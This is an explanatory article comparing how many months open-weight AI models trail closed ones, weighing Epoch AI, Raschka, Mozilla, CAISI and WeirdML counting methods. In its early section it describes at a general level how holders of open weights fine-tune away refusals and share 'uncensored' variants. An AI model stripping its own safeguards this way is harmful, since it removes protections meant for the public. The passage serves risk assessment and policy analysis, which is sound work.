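# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what happens when closed models are later opened

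## Open weights, closed weights and three ways to count the delay

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface. One company may offer both kinds. OpenAI, for example, keeps GPT-5 closed but has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the strongest models on its tests have always been closed. Open-weight models follow some months later. *Open-weight models*, a running list kept by the AI research institute Epoch AI, includes estimates of four months on a broad index of ability and six to seven months on a cyber index.

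A language model's weights are numbers. The model converts the text it receives into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. Training starts from random weights. The training program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Later rounds, known as post-training, turn the result into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Everything the model has learned, including when to refuse, is stored in the same files of weights. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion weights, according to Epoch AI's model database. At two bytes each, they fill about 470 gigabytes.

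People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some licences also forbid commercial use. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight*, describes a spectrum of access from systems a company keeps for internal use to releases with weights, data and code. Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become available to the public. A model past that boundary is open-weight, even if its licence is restrictive or its training data is secret.

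### What a holder of the weights can do

A person with hosted access sends a request and gets an answer back. The provider can filter both, keep logs, look for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model. It can do none of this when a person runs the weights on private hardware. No data goes back to the developer, and the model stays as it was on the day of the download, which is an advantage for a hospital with confidential records or a firm that has built a product on one version.

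The holder can also alter the model. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, and it can overwrite refusals because they lie in the same weights as everything else. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it by accident. Other methods edit the weights directly or merge two models into one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, traced both the benefits and the risks of open weights to the same few properties, including easier customisation and poor monitoring. The same access lets an attacker remove refusals and lets a researcher study a model's inner workings or adapt it to a language that its developer neglected.

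The contrast with hosted access is less sharp in practice. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the provider's servers, which can also override refusals. The largest open-weight models need costly hardware and skilled staff, so a lone amateur cannot modify them much. But it takes only one capable team to remove the refusals and post the altered version for everyone else. The think tank CFG notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already carries thousands of such "uncensored" variants.

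Publishing a model's weights is permanent because the developer does not know where the copies are and cannot control them. If a hosted model has a dangerous flaw, its provider can replace it for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers cannot roll back every copy or ensure that each one receives a safety update. People who intend harm have the least reason to install one. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

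### Two routes from closed to open

A capability that exists only in closed models can become openly available when another developer publishes the weights of a model that performs as well, or when the closed model's owner publishes its weights. Leaks and theft would be a third route, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

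When another developer catches up with a closed model, it does so with a different model, for which it chose its own data, size and post-training. It may also have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and can require only hosted access to the other model. Two models with the same average score may still differ considerably on any one task, and one may be much easier to adapt for harmful use. The closed model's owner has little control over when another developer catches up.

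When the owner publishes a closed model's weights, outsiders get the same model they had been using through the hosted service, unless the owner retrains it first. The downloaded model can do everything the hosted one could, without the provider's filters. In this case the owner chooses the date and can hold back the release if a late test goes badly.

### Measuring the delay

Lag is measured backward from today's best open-weight model to the time when the closed frontier, the best performance reached by any closed model, was at the same level. Catch-up time is measured forward from the release of a given closed model to the first open-weight model that matches it. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) called this interval the "policymaking runway" in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* and advised the government to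 monitor its length. Release delay is the time between a model's first hosted release and the publication of its own weights. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day, so it does not measure time.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on some test on 1 January, and a new closed model scores 110 on 1 May. On 1 July, an open-weight model becomes the first to pass 100, with a score of 104. How far behind is the open-weight model?

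The last closed model that the open model matches came out in January, which puts the open model six months behind. But no closed model scored above 100 until 1 May, so a model with 104 points would have led the field until then. Counted from that date, the open model is only two months behind. Both counts use the same three scores. They differ so much because the closed frontier jumped from 100 to 110, with no closed model scoring near 104.

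The score gap on 1 July is 6 points. The January model has a catch-up time of six months. The May model has no catch-up time yet because no open-weight model has reached 110, but it will be more than two months. Neither closed model has a release delay so far. If the owner of the May model published its weights on 1 August, the release delay would be three months. The catch-up time would end on the same day, because the opened model would match its own score. Catch-up time can therefore be shorter than release delay but never longer.

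Real studies use different counting rules, so a lag in months means little unless the rule is stated. AISI counts from the release date of a closed model with comparable results, which in the example would most naturally give six months. Epoch AI counts from the most recent day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better than the open-weight model. That would give two months, or zero if the scores were so noisy that 110 was not clearly better than 104. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), counts from the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. In the example that is the May model, which again gives two months. *How far behind are open models?*, from the maintainers of the WeirdML benchmark, measures the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model doing so. A threshold of 100 would give six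 months, and one of 104 would give two.

The date of measurement also matters. Later in the same example, a closed model scores 120 on 1 September and an open-weight model scores 112 on 1 October.

| Date | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Score gap | Months since release of last closed model matched | Months since closed frontier overtook the open-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
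| 1 July | 110 | 104 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 August | 110 | 104 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 September | 120 | 104 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 September | 120 | 104 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 October | 120 | 112 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Between 1 July and 30 September the best open-weight model does not change, so both versions of the lag grow by one day each day. They drop on 1 October, when a better open-weight model appears. The closed release of 1 September does not affect either version, though it adds ten points to the score gap. A lag measured on the day of an open-weight release is therefore at its lowest. Measured as in the last column of the table, the lag is two months on 1 July but averages about three and a half months over all days from July to September. Epoch AI averages over days, whereas yaroslavvb measures the gap on release days, so their results would differ even if they agreed on every score.

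A finished interval can also be dated by either the closed release or the open-weight release that matched it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched it on several thresholds with R1 on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?* assigns that interval to January, the date of the open-weight release, with good reason. An average by closed release date would have to leave out every model that nobody has matched yet. Among the newest closed models, it would count only those that open-weight developers matched quickly, so recent catch-up would look faster than it was.

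All of these are intervals between releases or scores. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards, but the time defenders have in practice may differ. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the decision to publish weights, separates the lag between release dates from two other delays, the time an attacker or defender needs to obtain an adequate substitute and the time until an attack or repair is in place. For example, a criminal group may take weeks to set up a model after its weights appear, while a hospital may take a year to patch its systems.

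### Testing a closed model as if it were open

An as-if-open test examines a model with private weights under some or all of the conditions that would apply if the weights were public. The testers might switch off the provider's filters, train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on harmful tasks or give it better tools and a larger computing budget before measuring what it can do. As Tse and colleagues explain, an ordinary test through the hosted service sets only a lower limit on what a determined holder of the weights could extract. Simulated tampering gives a better idea of the upper limit. AISI considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning,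 but it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Tests also differ in how many of the conditions they reproduce. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse before publishing the weights.

OpenAI was testing a model that it was about to release itself. A government or a defender usually wants to know what other developers' open-weight models will make possible once they catch up with today's closed models, which is harder to determine. NTIA described the abilities of closed models as one leading indicator, but not the only one, of what open-weight models would later be able to do. An as-if-open test is meant to make that indicator more accurate by measuring a closed model without the safeguards that an open-weight successor would also lack. Does such a test on a closed model today show what open-weight models will be able to do in a few months?

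## How Epoch AI counts the lag

Epoch AI has published three general estimates of the lag: about a year in November 2024, three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch changed its method each time, so these figures don't by themselves show that open-weight developers caught up quickly in 2025 and then lost a little ground. The same models on the same day can be a year behind by one method and two months behind by another.

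### From one year to three months

For the 2024 report, Epoch's researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. According to TIME, they compared the best open-weight and closed models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used to train each model. More computing power has usually meant a more capable model, although better algorithms can achieve the same with less. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, told TIME that the best open model performed as well as closed ones "with a lag of about one year". His team's best-known example was Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. It matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after OpenAI released it.

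The lag of "about a year" in Epoch AI's report varied by task, from roughly 5 to 22 months according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models. In a shorter analysis, updated in February 2025, Epoch AI compared scores instead of measuring the lag in time. OpenAI's closed model o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 29 points on a set of hard mathematics problems.

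In October 2025, Epoch AI switched to its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch drew one line for the best score of any model over time and another for the best open-weight score. The horizontal distance between the lines is how long open-weight models took to match a given score, and the vertical distance is how many points they trailed by on a given date. The horizontal distance averaged 3.5 months across all the scores where Epoch could measure it, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though the headline figure was three months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

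Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly different, statistically, from the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so Epoch counted it as a match after about 14 months. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128, so if Epoch had required a higher score than GPT-4's, the catch-up time could have been as long as the 16 months in the 2024 report.

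Averaging over scores also affects the result, because each point counts equally, no matter how long the closed frontier took to gain it. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scored only 128.4. Over the next 15 months, up to the release of GPT-5, the closed frontier rose by more than 21 points. The October average therefore mostly reflects this fast period and gives little weight to the slow year after GPT-4, when open-weight developers were far behind.

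Epoch's two methods give different lags for the same date. In November 2024, its first report put the best open-weight models about a year behind. According to the October 2025 analysis, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024. By that count, the best open-weight model was about two months behind in early November. The fall from a year to three months is therefore poor evidence of how fast open-weight developers were catching up.

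### The May 2026 calculation

In their May 2026 analysis for Epoch, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson averaged the lag over days instead of scores, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest index score so far and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average was four months.

Epoch uses a method called bootstrapping to decide what counts as "significantly better". An index score comes from a limited set of benchmark results, and a somewhat different set would have produced a somewhat different score. Epoch imitates this by drawing results at random from its own data until it has a new set of the same size, in which some results appear more than once and others are missing. It then recalculates the index from the new set, which gives every model a slightly different score, and repeats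 the process many times.

In each repetition, Epoch AI checks whether the open-weight model scores higher than the earlier leader. If it does so in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI treats the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up, even if it scores lower in all the others.

Both scores in each comparison come from the same repetition, because a random draw that raises one model's score may well raise the other's too. Comparing the scores within the same draw removes this shared movement, which makes the test stricter than checking whether the models' uncertainty ranges overlap. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8. These ranges overlap, but comparing the models within each draw can still show a clear difference between them.

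Even so, the 5% rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored less than two points below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025. By best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, but the 5% rule can give a shorter lag because the scores are so close.

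The four-month figure is thus closer to a minimum, the time for which closed models have been demonstrably ahead of the current open-weight level. It would also shrink with fewer benchmark results, even if the models stayed the same, because the scores would be noisier and more open-weight models would pass the 5% test. Six months is the better central estimate.

The score gap supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points over the period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. In that time, the closed frontier gained 9.4 points, measured from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest version in April 2026. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

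Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The evidence for this is thin. The unrounded October estimate was 3.5 months, and the May estimate of four months is well within the October confidence interval. The October estimate also covered almost three years and averaged over scores, while the May estimate covered five months and averaged over days. The half-month difference is small compared with the two-month difference between the results under the 5% rule and the stricter rule.

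The score gaps of 7 and 8 points are not fully comparable either, because Epoch re-estimates old models' scores when new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 in the October table to 147 in the May table, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The gap between them shrank from about 6 points to less than 3, though neither model had changed.

### What the index leaves out

Epoch says the true gap may be larger than four months, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. This is plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. For example, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

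The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. They may hold one back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. When they do, Epoch's data understates how capable the best closed models are. Epoch's May table lists one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, without a score.

Missing scores can also make the gap look too large. In October 2025, Epoch warned that it lacked enough results for new open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, which it expected to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had scored 140.8, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's 142.2. But the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which also had no score in October, reached 145.8, so the best open-weight model in October 2025 was stronger than Epoch's data showed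 at the time. In the May 2026 table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, still had no score, so it could not shorten the measured lag.

A general average combines skills with different lags. Besides the longer lag on its cyber index, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on its test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

### Llama 3.1 405B: 16 months or 71 days

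In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning author Raschka measured the lag for major open-weight models released since May 2024. For each one, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded its score and the release of its weights. By his count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, whereas Epoch's 2024 report had put it 16 months behind.

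Both figures can be right, because 16 months is how long open-weight models took to catch up with GPT-4, and 71 days is Llama's lag on its release day. Llama came out on 23 July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. By July, GPT-4 was no longer the leading model, and Llama had surpassed it. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch measured 33% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, 49% for GPT-4o and 51% for Llama 3.1 405B. An open-weight model from DeepSeek had already scored 42% on that test in May 2024.

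On Epoch's index, the original GPT-4 scores 126, Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.1 and GPT-4o scores 128.4. Measuring Llama's lag from GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 raises the comparison score by about two points but moves the starting date by 14 months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the closed models in July 2024 with 130, but Epoch allows for noise and did not consider it significantly better than Llama, so by that rule there was no lag.

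| How to count | Starting point | Result on 23 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time of GPT-4 (Epoch AI, 2024) | GPT-4, released 14 March 2023 | About 16 months |
| Time since a closed model first scored as high (Raschka) | GPT-4o, released 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| Time since the closed leader was last not significantly better (Epoch AI, 2025) | The same day, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the lead | None |

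The first row shows how long GPT-4's abilities were available only in closed models. It is of little use for judging how close Meta was to its competitors in July 2024, and the other two rows are better for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than one year ahead on prominent benchmarks, which is consistent with all of Epoch's later estimates but too broad to choose between them.

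On 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Llama's release, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering. The best closed score on Epoch's index rose that day from 130 to almost 137, and Llama's gap to it grew from about 2 points to almost 9. Under Epoch's rule, though, the lag at that point was only one day, because the best closed model the day before had not been significantly better than Llama.

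Such an advance also makes it harder to compare models over several years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* recounts that the older tests had become too easy for o1, so competition mathematics replaced grade-school problems and new sets of expert questions appeared. An index built from the new tests can measure old models poorly. The blogger yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite from a company that tests AI models, that their order is unreliable. Raschka instead used the same company's Progress Index to put older and newer models on a common scale.

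### How the lag grew after Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of Raschka's figures are lags on release day. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, had a shorter lag than any of them. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

When Raschka measured again on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with the same score. The lag had grown by 29 days, the time since the model's release, to 93 days. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points higher.

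Amazon had published Ergo's weights two days earlier, on 1 December. This did not reduce the overall lag, because Ergo scored only 323. It was the best open-weight model from a US company, but Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days before 3 December. By this measure, the leading US open-weight model was almost three months further behind than the leading Chinese one. Raschka's dates show when the public could use a model, and he adds that developers may have reached any of these scores earlier with models they kept private.

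### Mozilla's estimate from the length of tasks

The lag can also be measured by the length of tasks models can complete, instead of by benchmark scores. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data for a report it published on 15 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours by Mozilla's estimate, and open-weight models reached the same length about 4.4 months later.

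Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch's four months, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch's figure comes from a different period, uses a different measure, and would be six months under the stricter rule. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. This does not make the calculation wrong, but the choice of measure matters. The report's first edition, in July 2026, led with the claim that the performance gap had narrowed to just 3%, which is a difference in scores rather than time.

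If Mozilla's fitted trends continued, open-weight models would eventually catch up with closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open-weight models gain about 0.075 of a doubling per month. If the closed trend takes 4.4 months to cover the gap between them, the gap is 0.8 of a doubling and would close in about 11 months. If the 4.4 months is instead the time the open trend takes, the gap would close in about 15 months. Mozilla also writes in a chart caption that "the gap resets every release cycle", which is a good reason not to expect the gap to close so smoothly.

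Mozilla compared models through hosted services, but most people cannot run the best open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup in Mozilla's report lists at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 below. Tom's Hardware describes both gaps as larger than the reported four months. A well-equipped company can use the best open-weight model soon after its release, but someone with one graphics processor has to wait for a smaller model to become as good. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that this wait is up to a year from when a closed model first reaches a given level.

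### The forecast of zero on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) projected when the lag would disappear. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

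He doubted the result himself. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed almost flat throughout the period, at just under five months. Much of the drop in the overall index's lag had come from coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately, so the index had made progress in coding look like a general trend.

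A straight line is also the wrong shape for this lag, which cannot fall below zero, but the line would have gone negative on 4 December. Release-day figures for the same index had already turned upward. yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the smallest on record, but 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. The largest had been 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A line that starts near such a peak and ends near a low point will slope steeply downward even if the lag has since levelled off.

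Raschka happened to publish his count on 3 December 2026, the date Dborin had forecast for open-weight models to catch up, and found a lag of 93 days. His Progress Index is a different measure from the Intelligence Index, so this is not an exact test of Dborin's line. But for the forecast to have come true, an open-weight model would have had to match the best closed model on the company's Intelligence Index while the best open-weight model trailed by 31 points on its Progress Index.

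## The eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. On 1 May 2026, a week after the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported that this open-weight model was about eight months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. At the end of May, Epoch AI published an average lag of four months.

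Epoch AI and CAISI measured different things. Epoch AI averaged the daily gap from January to May, counted close scores as ties, and had no score for V4 Pro. CAISI tested V4 Pro and compared Chinese models with US ones, whether or not their weights were public. Epoch AI has made the same national comparison on its own index and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. But that average includes the long time Chinese models took to match GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to the gap in 2026.

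### What CAISI tested

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. Seven of the benchmarks are public. The other two are PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation has not published, though a few third parties may have seen them. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles test abstract reasoning. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April.

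| Domain | Benchmark | Public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | No | 46 | 63 | 79 |
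| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and was within two points of it on both science tests. It was five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of reported bugs in real software. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the three remaining tests. Two of these are the unpublished tests. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is a public set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, but DeepSeek had not reported a result on it. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of these challenges and estimated its score on the full set.

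### From test answers to months

To combine the results, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model a single ability score, θ, and each task a single difficulty score, δ. A model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it has a 50% chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

Abilities and difficulties are both unknown beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best explain the record of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve is rated hard, and a model that solves many hard tasks is rated able. Because the fit places all tasks on one scale, CAISI can compare models that attempted different sets of tasks, and it can estimate V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset. Epoch's index has the same statistical basis, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it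 estimates one difficulty for each benchmark, while CAISI estimates one for each task.

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so their odds differ by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a 93% chance of success. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. But if V4 Pro solves a task 99% of the time, the same 460 points add less than one percentage point. This is why the mathematics tests, on which all three models scored above 90%, are of little use for distinguishing them.

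Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds on any given task.

To convert the score gap into months, CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to a US model of similar ability, GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also drew separate straight lines through the scores of the leading US and Chinese models over time. The US line runs roughly eight months ahead.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points. If V4 Pro and GPT-5 are level, the US frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about two weeks of progress. The margin covers only chance variation in the results on these tests, and a different choice of tests could change the eight-month estimate by much more.

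### Objections to the evaluation

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they cannot tell whether its tasks are fair or whether V4 Pro failed because of a quirk in the setup. The usual defence of secret tests is that developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI argues that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own. Scale has a stake in this, since it had just built a chemistry benchmark with the agency. A better defence of PortBench is that V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by about as much on it as on the public hacking challenges and on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation.

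CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by result. One of its charts exaggerates the contrast by showing only the tests on which V4 Pro falls behind, next to the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. But the score of 800 also includes the tests on which V4 Pro did well.

The choice of comparison models is a more serious problem. CAISI's results table has columns for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, but none for GPT-5, the model V4 Pro is supposed to match. CAISI picked GPT-5.4 mini to compare costs because it was the only US model neither significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, includes some of GPT-5's scores: 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on both OTIS-AIME and SMT. V4 Pro scored higher on all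 four benchmarks.

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. But if the scores are comparable and the two models are level overall, V4 Pro must trail GPT-5 on some of the other tests, and the table does not show which or by how much. CAISI's best defense is that the estimate does not depend on the models in the table, since the trend chart draws on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones that the table leaves out. Publishing GPT-5's full results would still have made the main finding much easier to check.

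The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the possibility that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the government has an interest in showing that US companies lead. NIST's press release on earlier DeepSeek models, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, announced that they lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which would be an odd result to publish if it wanted to make DeepSeek look bad. AISI, a British government body, also reached a similar view on cyber skills. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, it placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about eight and five months before V4 Pro.

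The Decoder also notes that the gap looks steady on the Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI's chart shows it widening. The newsletter Interconnects has questioned that index. Its author would bet that the index is somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier, and doubts that open models are closer than ever.

### Public and private benchmarks

The maintainers of WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the broadest evidence on whether public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. On nine public and eight private benchmarks, they measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. The score thresholds were usually five percentage points apart, and about 110 of the measured lags passed their checks. Open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8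 to 10 months, almost twice as long, on the private ones.

The lag followed a similar trend in the public and private sets, although they have no benchmark in common. It was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two kinds of test can also give very different results for the same model, as they did for R1. It matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, but an earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, found that no open-weight model had caught up with the o1 generation on WeirdML after 11 months.

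The factor of two is rough. Many of the older public scores come from the developers themselves. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first decision on which intervals to keep, and the maintainers overruled it only to restore intervals it had rejected. Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and ARC's testers send their puzzles to closed models through the developers' own servers. If this exposure helped closed models, they crossed thresholds too early, which makes the private lag look longer than it should. The maintainers suspect that the lag on real work is even longer than the private lag, because open-weight developers may also train on the kinds of task that private tests contain.

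CAISI's eight-month estimate and Epoch's four-month estimate match the ranges for private and public tests well, respectively, but this is partly luck, because seven of the nine tests in CAISI's table are public.

### Hosting faults

According to the same analysis, one source of error affects only open-weight models. To keep their questions from leaking, people with private benchmarks often avoid a Chinese developer's own servers and rent the model from another company that promises to keep no data. If that company has set the model up badly, the answers may be slightly worse but still look normal, so the tester can't easily notice the problem. METR, the WeirdML maintainers, and Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) all use outside hosts. Any loss of quality would make the lag look longer, mainly on private benchmarks, so it could explain some of the difference between public and private results.

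It cannot account for CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines that it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To rule out errors in its setup, CAISI repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond and got the same result. This check is good but limited, because GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, while PortBench and the hacking challenges require a model to use tools over many steps. A fault that appears only in long sessions could go unnoticed.

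A model can also score badly because the test setup doesn't suit it, even when nothing is broken. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and token budget, which is fair but may suit some models better than others. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, in July, the model scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt from its developer, Z.ai. However, poor use of tools would not explain V4 Pro's result on ARC-AGI-2, since a model can solve those puzzles without tools.

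### Training for the tests, or weaker skills

V4 Pro may have scored low on the unpublished tests because DeepSeek trained for the public ones, or because the model is weak at the skills the unpublished tests measure. The two software tests allow the closest comparison because they cover the same domain. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the private one, which suggests that DeepSeek trained for public benchmarks.

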